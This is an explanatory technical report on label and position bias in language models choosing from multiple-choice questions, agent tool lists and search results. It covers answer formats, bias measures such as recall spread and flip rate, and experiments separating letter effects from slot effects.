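# Label and position bias in language models answering multiple-choice questions and choosing from lists

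## How labels and order enter a multiple-choice or list prompt

Label bias and position bias are two ways the layout of a list can sway a language model choosing from it. Each option in a multiple-choice question has a label, the symbol in front of it (A, B, 1), and a slot, its place in the list (first, second and so on). Label bias is a preference for options with a certain label; some papers call it token bias. Position bias is a preference for options in certain slots, whatever their labels. Observers can often see only that a model answers "A" too frequently. This pattern is called selection bias when the effects of label and position haven't been separated.

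Both biases distort benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because many benchmarks are multiple-choice. If a model favours the first option, its score depends partly on where the test writers put the right answers. Some fairly recent models still have this problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show more position bias in other languages than in English, though DeepSeek-V4 performed almost evenly across positions.

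Software agents also choose from lists, such as when they pick a tool to call or a part of a web page to click. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, shuffled such lists once and counted the choices that changed. When the open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B picked the next page element for a web agent, the shuffle changed 15% and 7% of their choices, respectively, even after training on randomly ordered lists. On a broader set of questions, two commercial services changed 4.7% and 7.6% of their answers after the shuffle, compared with 1.3% and 0.7% when they received the identical question twice. The effect can be much larger in choices between two texts, some of them product descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that order alone decided 40% of the pairs in the median run and 84% in the worst.

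### From a question to an answer

A tokenizer cuts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model handles as a single unit. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. At "temperature zero", a common setting in tests, the software always picks the most probable token.

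The following prompt adapts a question with which Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, illustrate the usual layout:

```
Question: Which of these is a renewable source of energy?
A. Coal
B. Solar power
C. Natural gas
D. Oil
Answer:
```

The last line makes a label a likely next token. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.45, A 0.20, C 0.10 and D 0.05. The remaining 0.20 is spread over tokens that are not labels, such as a line break or the word "The". There are several ways to turn these probabilities into an answer, which this report calls answer formats, and they sometimes give different answers.

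### The answer formats

The simplest way to read a model's answer is to compare the probabilities of the four label tokens, ignoring every other token, and take the largest. In this example, that gives B. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used this method on open models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, as did the mainstream evaluation tools of the time. Dividing each of the four numbers by their sum, 0.80, gives probabilities over the options: 0.56 for B, 0.25 for A, 0.13 for C and 0.06 for D. This is also the standard way to turn a language model into a decision model, which returns probabilities over the given options in one pass and writes no text. A program can then act on the answer at once or hold back when the confidence is low. Teng and colleagues call this a System One model.

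Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The evaluator then has to let the model generate a label and find it in the reply. The two methods can give different results because a model may not begin its reply with the letter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told several small models of the day to give only a single letter, but Gemma-7b mostly began with the word "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models began with a space. The most probable letter at the first token differed from the choice in the full reply on 10% of questions for Mistral-7b and 57% for Gemma-7b. Gemma's score on MMLU, a large benchmark of four-option exam questions, was 30.2% when judged by the first token and 50.8% when judged by the full reply. *My Answer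 is C* (2024) likewise found that the first token misrepresents the written answer, and that reading it shows more selection bias. Part of a measured bias may therefore come from how the answer is read, at least in models that do not reliably start with the letter.

The cloze method, named after the fill-in-the-blank exercise, does without labels altogether. The prompt holds only the question. The evaluator appends each option's text in turn and measures how probable the model finds it. For a prompt $x$ and an option $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the log-likelihood is

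$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

Each additional token lowers this sum, so long options tend to score lower. The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the option's length, which can change the answer. Suppose "Coal" is one token with a log-probability of −2.2, while "Solar power" is two tokens with −1.9 and −0.7. "Coal" has the higher sum (−2.2 against −2.6), but "Solar power" has the higher average per token (−1.3 against −2.2). Lee and colleagues divide by the number of tokens. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, test division by the number of characters, and the evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues maintain offers division by bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-probability of the option's text without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because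 it is common.

A cloze prompt never lists the options, so neither labels nor positions can bias the answer. But the model also cannot compare the options with one another, and a question that begins "Which of these" hardly makes sense without them. Across 22 models, Lee and colleagues measured an average accuracy on MMLU of 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a scene, cloze scoring did better, with 70.8% against 34.4% for letters. Changing the format to avoid the biases therefore also changes what the test measures. Cloze scoring remains common for base models, which have had no training in following instructions. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, scores base models this way and asks instruction-tuned models to write their answers.

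Papers use the word "cloze" for different formats. Qian and colleagues distinguish true cloze from a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the options without labels and the evaluator scores their full texts. Zheng and colleagues used this hybrid for open models when they removed the option letters, but called it cloze. The difference matters here because only the hybrid has slots.

Finally, the model can generate the option's text or name. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters for gpt-3.5-turbo, they required the model to write out the whole option and compared it with the correct one. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, put a plain dash before every option and ask for the full answer. Because exact comparison fails if the model paraphrases, they use a second, small model to find the option closest in meaning to the answer. An agent also uses this format when it names a tool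 or gives the address of a page.

### Why the usual layout hides the cause

In the standard layout, the letters run down the list in alphabetical order, so B is always second. Shuffling the options does not change this. If the option "solar power" moves from second place to fourth, its label changes from B to D.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) report an early example in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the model put the highest probability on "A", meaning pizza. When they swapped pizza and French beans, the model still put the highest probability on "A", which now meant French beans. The model was not choosing by content, but a preference for either the letter A or the first position would produce this result. Asking more questions in the same layout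 would not distinguish the two preferences, because A would always label the first option.

What does help is to print the letters out of order:

```
B. Coal
D. Solar power
A. Natural gas
C. Oil
```

A model biased towards the letter A now tends to choose the third line, and a model biased towards the first slot tends to choose the option marked B. The unusual layout may itself reduce accuracy somewhat, but it separates label bias from position bias. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) applied the same idea to long numbered lists by reversing the numbers. The models still favoured the early slots, which suggests that position caused the bias in that setting. Zheng and colleagues had traced most of the selection bias in their 2023 experiments to the label tokens.

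### The same options as search results

Much of what an agent chooses from has no letters. A search tool typically returns JSON, a plain-text format for data in which square brackets enclose an ordered list, called an array. The four options above could reach a model like this:

```json
{
  "results": [
    {"id": "k7f3", "title": "Coal", "url": "example.org/coal"},
    {"id": "m19c", "title": "Solar power", "url": "example.org/solar-power"},
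    {"id": "b52x", "title": "Natural gas", "url": "example.org/natural-gas"},
    {"id": "t80d", "title": "Oil", "url": "example.org/oil"}
  ]
}
```

The format follows OpenAI's developer guide *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, under which search tools should return a "results" array whose items each have an id, a title and a URL. The items in Anthropic's *Web search tool* have a title, a URL and the date of the page's last update, but no id.

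Unlike the lettered question, the array is an unlabelled list. Its items have no labels made for answering, so the model has to name its choice by title, URL or content, and a standing preference for the letter A cannot affect that choice. The field names ("title", "url") cannot favour one item over another either, since every item repeats them. The order is unchanged, with solar power second in both the array and the question, and the model still reads the items one after another.

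The id is a borderline case. In OpenAI's scheme, the model opens a document by passing its id to a second tool, so the id does serve as an answer. If the id is an arbitrary string that differs from search to search, the model can hardly have a consistent preference for it. But the sample server in OpenAI's guide numbers items that come without a file id "vs_0", "vs_1" and so on, by their place in the list. These ids have the same defect as the letter B, because each one always goes with the same position.

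Search results also differ from exam options in where their order comes from. The order of options in a benchmark should mean nothing. Teng and colleagues note that the order of an agent's list may come from a tool registry, a database query, the layout of a page or the ranking of a search system. Of these, only the search ranking can make an early position informative, because the system places the items it scores as better matches first. This first-stage order makes it harder to call a preference for early results a mistake, unless an experimenter has shuffled the list.

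### What an experiment can vary

An experiment on these biases can vary the labels, the answer format and the position of each option. Nowak and colleagues formalise an evaluation in nearly the same way, as a set of labels, an ordering of the options and a rule for extracting the answer. They add a fourth part, the solved examples that some prompts include before the real question, because a model may also pick up a pattern in the positions of the right answers in those examples.

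| Layout | Label shown | Answer format | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lettered question | A to D in order | label | always goes with the same label |
| Letters out of order | A to D, mixed | label | separate from the label |
| Lettered question, answer in words | A to D in order | option's text | always goes with the same label |
| Dashes or bare lines (hybrid) | none, or the same for all | option's text | present |
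| Cloze | none | likelihood of the option's text | none |
| JSON array | none, sometimes an id | title, URL or id | present |

Taking the letters out of a question usually means that the model must answer in words, so if the bias then falls, the cause could be either the missing letters or the new answer format. Nowak and colleagues separate the two by testing all four combinations of letters or dashes in the prompt with a letter or the full text as the answer. In one combination, the options are marked with dashes but the model must still answer with a letter, so it has to work out which position in the list each letter stands for.

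## Measures of label and position bias

Some measures of bias describe which labels or positions a model favours on average, and others describe how often its answers change when the same options are reordered. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so it matters which kind a paper reports. Below, $K$ is the number of options and $N$ is the number of questions.

### Counting the chosen labels

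The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the model chooses each label. If it chooses label $k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ questions, that share is $f_k = n_k / N$. Zheng and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers under each letter. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while an unbiased model would choose each about 25% of the time.

This works only because the correct answers were evenly placed. Suppose A is correct on 40% of a test's questions and each other letter on 20%. A model that answers everything correctly chooses A 40% of the time and looks biased, while a model that avoids A could choose each letter 25% of the time and look fair.

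One fix is to compare how often a model chooses each label with how often that label is correct. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this with the choice Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. However, the frequencies can match by accident, since a model may choose A as often as A is correct but on the wrong questions.

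### Recall spread

Zheng and colleagues prefer to group the questions by the label of the correct answer and compute the accuracy within each group. This accuracy is the label's recall, $r_k$. Recall spread (RStd) is the standard deviation of the recalls around their mean $\bar r$:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

If a model is right on 70% of the questions whose answer is A, 60% for B, and 55% each for C and D, the mean is 60%. The deviations from the mean are 10, 0, −5 and −5, and their squares add up to 150. Dividing by four gives 37.5, and the square root is about 6.1 percentage points. Some statistical software divides by $K-1$ by default, which would give 7.1, but Wang and colleagues' formula explicitly divides by four. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) also defines a relative version that divides the spread by the overall accuracy, which gives about 0.10 here.

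An uneven number of correct answers per label has little effect on recall spread, since each recall is a percentage of its own group, but the groups contain different questions, which can distort the comparison. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 41 questions in their MMLU sample whose correct answer was an option like "all of the above", and in 37 of them that option was D. One of their methods scored each option separately, which makes such answers hard to recognise. When they left these questions out, GPT-4.1 mini's recall at D under that method rose from 77.4% to 82.6%, so part of the low figure was due to the questions rather than a bias against D.

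Hanna and Feng's remedy is to ask every question once per rotation of its options and pool the results. Each question then counts once towards every label's recall, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Chance still produces some spread in recall between labels, typically two or three percentage points for an unbiased model with 250 questions per label and a true accuracy of 60%.

When the option letters are printed in order, each letter always appears in the same position, so recall spread mixes label bias with position bias. Printing the letters out of order lets the experimenter compute recall spread separately by label and by position.

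### Moving the correct answer

The answer-moving test places the correct answer in the same slot for every question, measures accuracy, and repeats this for each slot. If $A_k$ is the accuracy with the correct answer in slot $k$, the largest gap between slots is

$$\Delta = \max_k A_k - \min_k A_k.$$

When Zheng and colleagues ran the test on llama-30B, its MMLU accuracy was 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D, a gap of 27.0 points. The recall of A in an ordinary run is the accuracy on only the questions whose answer is already at A, while the test measures accuracy on all the questions by moving every answer there.

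*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* also reports the gap, which is easy to interpret because it is the number of points a test writer could add or remove just by choosing where to put the correct answers. It depends only on the slots with the highest and lowest accuracy, so accuracies of 70, 55, 55 and 55% give the same gap as 70, 70, 55 and 55%. Longer lists also tend to produce larger gaps by chance, because they have more slots that could come out unusually high or low. The method of moving the correct option may matter too. Swapping it with the option in the target slot leaves the others in place, while rotating the list moves all of them, so the two procedures may give somewhat different results.

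### Flip rate

Flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when the options are reordered. Let $z_q(\pi)$ be the option the model chooses for question $q$ under order $\pi$, identified by its content and not by its letter. For a set $S$ of tested orders,

$$\text{FL} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{q : z_q(\pi) \text{ is not the same for all } \pi \in S\}\bigr|.$$

A model that always answers "A" flips on every question if $S$ contains all the rotations, because A stands for a different option in each one. The formula doesn't involve the correct answer, so it also works for lists without one.

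Papers use the name for several different quantities. Teng and colleagues compare the original order with a single shuffle. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count a question as flipped if its answer changes anywhere among the $K$ rotations. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, take the share of pairs of orders that give different answers:

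$$\text{FL}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\binom{|S|}{2}^{-1}\sum_{\{\pi,\pi'\}\subseteq S}\mathbf{1}\,[z_q(\pi)\neq z_q(\pi')].$$

Suppose a model chooses "solar power" under three rotations and "coal" under the fourth. Ok and colleagues' definition counts this question as a full flip. Liu and colleagues' definition counts it as half, since three of the six pairs of rotations disagree. A single shuffle might not detect the change. Wang and colleagues use the entropy of the answers over repeated shuffles, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of shuffles that give answer $i$. The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 0.81 bits for this three-to-one split.

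A model can have a low flip rate and still be wrong, since it can choose the same wrong option every time. A low flip rate may also just mean that the test is easy. Ok and colleagues show that the flip rate cannot exceed $K(1-A)$, where $A$ is the average accuracy over the $K$ rotations of each question, because a question that flips must have a wrong answer in at least one rotation. At 95% accuracy with four options, at most 20% of questions can flip. *Maya a1* (2026) warns that ambiguous questions, by contrast, keep the flip rate above zero, and so compares models only on the same questions.

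### Why recall spread and flip rate can disagree

The table below shows a hypothetical model's answers to eight questions with four options each. The entries are the slots the model chooses as the options rotate.

| Question | Correct answer in slot 1 | In slot 2 | In slot 3 | In slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
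| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct answers | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The model finds the correct answer to questions 1 to 4 wherever it is. On question 5 it always picks the first option, on question 6 the second, and so on. It picks each slot in 8 of the 32 choices, and accuracy is 62.5% in every column. Recall spread and the largest gap are both zero. Yet the answers to half the questions depend entirely on the order, so the flip rate is 50%.

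Ok and colleagues give the exact relation. Over a full set of rotations, a question whose answer never changes adds one choice to every slot. Only the questions that flip can make the slots' shares uneven, which means that

$$\text{SD}(f) = \text{FL}\times\text{SD}(g).$$

Here $f$ is the slot shares over all questions, and $g$ is the same shares over only the flipping questions. Recall spread also equals the flip rate times a standard deviation, in this case that of accuracy on the flipping questions across slots. In the table, the preferences on questions 5 to 8 cancel, so this standard deviation is zero. A model that flips on only 10% of questions but always chooses the first slot on those questions would have a recall spread of 4.3 points.

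Real models behave almost like the invented one. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its recall spread on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions. It mostly preferred the response shown first on 17 of them, which is consistent with no overall preference for either position. But position had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately.

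### Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every order tested. With $c_q$ as the correct option,

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[z_q(\pi)=c_q \text{ for all } \pi\in S].$$

The invented model's worst-case accuracy is 50%, which is 12.5 points below its average accuracy. The worst order can differ from question to question, so there may be no single arrangement of the test that produces a score this low. Subtracting both the any-change flip rate and the worst-case accuracy from 1 gives the share of questions on which the model chooses the same wrong answer in every order, $1-\text{FL}-A_{\text{worst}}$.

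Worst-case accuracy depends on how many orders the experimenter tries, because each further order can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Four options have $4! = 24$ possible orders and ten have 3,628,800, so most studies use only $K$ balanced orders for $K$ options, with each option appearing once in each position. Liu and colleagues found that the decision model Kev 9B answered 65.3% of 300 MMLU questions correctly under all four balanced orders, but only 61.0% under all 24 orders. On 100 questions with ten options, the figure fell from 39.0% with ten balanced orders to 35.0% with 50 random ones, which are still a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

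The any-change flip rate has the same limitation, since trying more orders can raise it but never lower it. Rotations also keep most options in the same sequence. If "solar power" comes right after "coal" in the original list, it does so in every rotation except the one that puts it at the top. Testing only rotations may therefore miss a preference that depends on which option comes just before another.

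### Repeating the identical request

Models can change their answers even when the order stays the same. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated identical tool-calling tasks on three hosted models at temperature zero, and 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the outcomes changed at least once. Such variation can arise because servers process requests in batches, and a different batch can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), changing the batch size altered up to 3.0% of a small model's choices.

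A flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, the share of answers that change when the model receives the identical request again. Subtracting the baseline leaves the excess due to reordering, which is 3.4 and 6.9 percentage points for the two commercial services that Teng and colleagues tested with shuffled options. The correction matters little when the flip rate is very high. The small models in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* changed at most 4.2% of their answers between runs with the same option order, but 38% to 73% when the options were reordered.

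The baseline must use the same number of requests per question as the flip rate it corrects. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of departing from the model's usual answer. Two identical requests will then disagree about 2% of the time, and four will show some disagreement about 4% of the time. A flip rate over four rotations should therefore be compared with four identical requests. The baseline is also an estimate. *Exact on Paper* (2026) ran the same questions after each of three server restarts, and pairs of runs disagreed on between 0.74% and 1.83% of the questions. It recommends at least three runs, because a single pair might give a baseline that is too low or too high.

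When a service returns probabilities, the same comparison can detect changes too small to alter the answer. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) measures these changes with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of option probabilities. For the commercial decision model Jev on one dataset, this distance averaged 0.168 after a reordering and 0.042 after an exact repeat. On average, reordering therefore shifted about 17 percentage points of probability between options, and repetition shifted about 4.

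### Lists with no correct answer

Recall, the answer-moving test and worst-case accuracy all require a correct answer, which a list of hotels or products usually lacks. The selection share of a slot doesn't. It is the share of lists from which the model picks the item in that slot:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\text{the item chosen from list } i \text{ is in slot } k].$$

If the options are in random order, a model without position bias has $s_k = 1/K$ for every slot, apart from random variation. If they are in the order produced by a search system's first stage, the shares would also reflect that ranking.

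A randomised choice experiment goes a step further and randomises the items' features as well as their slots. Its measure is the average effect of a slot, in percentage points. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model chooses an item and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of slot $k$ compared with the first slot is

$$\tau_k = P(Y=1 \mid \text{slot } k) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{slot } 1),$$

averaged over the other features. The technical name is the average marginal component effect. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, gave models lists of five invented hotels with random prices, ratings and other features, and asked for the name of one hotel. Across their twelve models, a hotel's chance of being chosen was 3.7 points lower in the fifth slot than in the first.

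Baig and colleagues estimated the effects with a linear regression of $Y$ on the slot and the hotel's features. Because hotels were assigned to slots at random, comparing selection shares between slots would estimate the same effects, but the regression also adjusts for chance differences in price or rating. They clustered the standard errors by list because choosing one hotel means rejecting the other four, so the five observations in a list are not independent.

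This measure suits unlabelled lists because the model can answer with a name and the effect of a slot can be compared directly with the effects of real features. In the hotel experiment, raising the price from $129 to $249 a night lowered a hotel's chance of selection by 30.0 percentage points, about eight times as much as moving it from the first slot to the last.

The size of a slot effect depends on the lists used to measure it. An effect of two percentage points is modest in a list of five, where an item has a 20% chance of selection on average, but it would double the average 2% chance in a list of 50. Position also has less influence when one item is clearly the best, so experiments with many closely matched items tend to find larger effects. Since $\tau_k$ is an average, it can be zero for a model that favours the first slot in some lists and the last in others. Detecting this requires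 showing the model the same list in several orders and computing a flip rate.

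## The evidence that label tokens cause the bias

The best-known evidence that an option's letter matters more than its position comes from Zheng and colleagues, who ran their experiments in 2023 and presented them in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers had noticed that GPT-4, when comparing two answers, tended to prefer the first, and had attributed this to position. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the first answer was also labelled "Assistant 1", so the preference could equally have been for the label.

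They tested gpt-3.5-turbo and 19 open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The questions came from MMLU, from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. The answer-moving test gave these accuracies on MMLU for six of the models, in per cent:

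| Model | Original order | All answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

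Llama-30B was 14 points behind gpt-3.5-turbo with the options in their original order, but ahead of it when every correct answer was at A. The models also did best on different letters: llama-30B on A, llama-2-70B on B, falcon-40B on C and its instruction-tuned version on D. A general tendency to favour the start or end of a list would not produce this pattern, although models might differ in the positions they favour as easily as in the letters.

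Each model's preference was moderately stable across subjects. Llama-30B leaned towards A and B on all the benchmarks, and gpt-3.5-turbo towards C and B. But adding five solved examples to the prompt could change the preference, as when Llama-30B went from avoiding C to favouring it.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove a suspected cause and check whether the effect remains. In one, they printed the letters in random order. In the other, they removed the letters and took the option's text as the answer. They also tried other labels. The table gives the results for gpt-3.5-turbo, with recall spread in percentage points.

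| Labels | MMLU spread | ARC spread | MMLU accuracy | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| A/B/C/D shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% | 82.4% |

Shuffling the letters barely changed the spread between the recalls of A, B, C and D on MMLU. If position alone caused the bias, shuffling should have evened out the recalls, because each letter then appears in every slot about equally often. Chance would account for less than one point of the spread on a benchmark of about 14,000 questions. Removing the letters eliminated most of the spread. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was token bias, meaning that the model gives some letter tokens more probability than others before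 it takes the options into account.

Simple instructions did not remove the bias. The spread for gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU was 6.1 points when the prompt said the options were in random order and asked the model to consider them fairly, and 4.5 points when the model reasoned step by step.

Averaged over all 20 models, removing the letters lowered the spread by 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, however, the spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 points for llama-30B and from 6.7 to 6.1 for falcon-40B, and it rose from 4.1 to 4.9 for llama-2-70B and from 7.5 to 9.6 for llama-2-13B. The spread for both llama-2 models also rose on ARC, from 6.0 to 11.5 for llama-2-13B, but fell on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label and position bias had partly cancelled each other out in these two llama-2 models, so that removing one exposed the other.

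Any bias that remains when the prompt has no letters must have another cause, and position is the obvious candidate. The study did find position bias, though it described it as irregular and dependent on the model and the task. It claimed that label tokens are a primary cause of selection bias, not that position has no effect. The models it tested are now old. *RBCorr* (2026) tested newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and found that they chose the letters fairly evenly on four-option questions.

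### Limits of the shuffling test

An unchanged spread after shuffling shows that label bias exists, but not that position bias is absent. Suppose that a correct answer gains $\ell_k$ points of recall from carrying letter $k$ and $p_k$ points from being in slot $k$, and that the two effects simply add up. When the letters are in order, letter and slot always coincide, so the variance of the recalls (the square of the recall spread) is

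$$\text{Var}(\ell+p)=\text{Var}(\ell)+\text{Var}(p)+2\,\text{Cov}(\ell,p).$$

When the letters are shuffled, the slot effects average out for each letter, and the variance in recall is $\text{Var}(\ell)$. This equals the variance with the letters in order, $\text{Var}(\ell+p)$, if there are no slot effects. The two are also equal if $\text{Var}(p)=-2\,\text{Cov}(\ell,p)$, which can happen when the slot effects are negatively correlated with the letter effects. For example, suppose the letter effects are +6, 0, 0 and −6 for A to D, and the slot effects are −6, +6, −6 and +6. With the letters in order, the combined effects are 0, +6, −6 and 0. The slot effects alone have a spread of 6 points, but the recall spread is 4.2 points both before and after shuffling.

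The effects would offset each other this closely only by coincidence. Label bias is the more likely explanation for gpt-3.5-turbo, because its spread stayed about the same on two benchmarks and was very small without letters. The argument is weaker for models that still had a sizeable spread without letters, so some later experiments measure the effect of position directly.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling experiment on MMLU with 11 open models and called the result inconclusive. They moved each option together with its letter, so the letters appeared out of order. Accuracy fell for every model. The spread rose for five models and fell for six. Some of the changes were large, with the spread rising from 8.5 to 23.7 points for Llama-2-7b and falling from 11.0 to 1.9 for Llama-2-70b-chat.

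If these figures are spreads over letters, as in the original experiment, they suggest that the bias has different causes in different models. The bias of Llama-2-70b-chat almost disappeared once letters were no longer tied to positions, which suggests that most of it came from position. In Llama-2-7b, a position preference may have been hiding part of a letter preference. Alternatively, the unusual layout may have made the questions harder for the model, so that it defaulted to a preferred letter.

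The same ambiguity affects PriDe, the correction method that Zheng and colleagues propose. PriDe estimates how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of content. It does this by reordering the options under letters that stay in place, so the estimate includes position bias, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, although many papers treat it as a measure of label bias. Ok and colleagues found that when rotating the options changed a model's answers, the answers leaned towards the letters with the highest estimates. A bias towards the positions where those letters always appear would also produce this result.

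### The change of answer format

Removing the letters has a different problem because it also changes the answer format. Alzahrani and colleagues happened to test that change by itself. They left the lettered prompt unchanged but compared the likelihoods of the option texts, divided by length, instead of the likelihoods of the letters. They call this hybrid scoring, although other papers use that name for prompts without letters.

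The average spread of their 11 models on MMLU fell from 7.7 to 3.7 points, and it fell for nine of them. This is roughly the same proportion as in the 2023 experiments, where removing the letters as well cut the average from 12.4 to 6.0. Six Llama 2 models appear in both studies:

| Model | Letters removed, text as answer | Letters kept, text as answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 → 11.2 | 8.5 → 3.8 |
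| Llama-2-7B-chat | 13.5 → 5.7 | 16.1 → 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 → 9.6 | 12.0 → 5.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 14.3 → 2.9 | 12.8 → 4.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 3.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 12.8 → 7.0 | 11.0 → 3.4 |

The starting values differ between the studies, by 14.5 points for Llama-2-7B, so details of the prompt or software matter a lot. Only changes within a column are therefore comparable. Still, the right-hand column shows that the spread can fall by half or more while the letters remain in the prompt.

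This result is compatible with label bias, which cannot directly affect an answer given as text. But the result could also arise because option texts differ widely in how probable their wording is. The model may choose an option with very likely wording wherever it is in the list, so a mild preference for the first slot would change fewer answers than it does when the model chooses between four single letters. In that case, the drop in spread would overstate the role of the letters.

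The accuracies give some support to this second explanation for the open models. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters for llama-13B, its spread on MMLU fell from 17.4 to 2.6 points, but its accuracy also fell from 34.6% to 29.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Alzahrani and colleagues kept the letters but scored the answer text, their models lost between 4 and 17 points of accuracy. The gpt-3.5-turbo result is easier to interpret, because the model wrote out its answers and lost only half a point on MMLU. Nowak and colleagues separate the two changes by testing four combinations of label and answer format.

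### Rare symbols as labels

Shuffling the letters had been mostly inconclusive, so Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A to D with symbols that have no natural order. One set contained common characters ($, &, # and @) and the other contained rare ones (œ, §, the Cyrillic letter Ze and ü). If a model prefers A because it has seen A so often as an answer, rare symbols might reduce the bias.

They mostly did the opposite. On the full MMLU, accuracy fell for all 11 models with both sets. The rare symbols raised the spread of ten models and left Llama-2-70b's unchanged at 3.2 points. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was the worst affected, with its spread rising from 4.0 to 39.1 points and its accuracy falling from 54.5% to 29.9%. Some of these models evidently struggle to use an unfamiliar symbol as a label, and then choose the same one repeatedly.

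When the symbols stay in a fixed order, a model that keeps choosing the same symbol could instead be choosing the same position. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore shuffled the rare symbols while leaving the option texts in place. For comparison, they also shuffled the texts while leaving the symbols in place. They used about 300 questions from three MMLU subjects, after rewriting options that depend on the order, such as "all of the above".

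Shuffling the texts lowered the average spread only slightly, from 25.3 to 24.4 points, while shuffling the symbols lowered it to 18.2. Part of the bias therefore seems to depend on which symbol appears in which slot, but a large part remains when the symbols are shuffled. The models again differed, with the spread falling from 41.9 to 12.4 points for phi-2 but staying at 22.8 for Yi-6B.

These figures are rough, because with about 75 questions per symbol and accuracies around 35%, even an unbiased model would typically show a spread of four or five points. A single spread per model also doesn't separate bias towards the symbol from bias towards the slot. Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that models are always biased towards some label symbols, but said they could not quantify the separate effects or explain them.

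### Possible origins of a label preference

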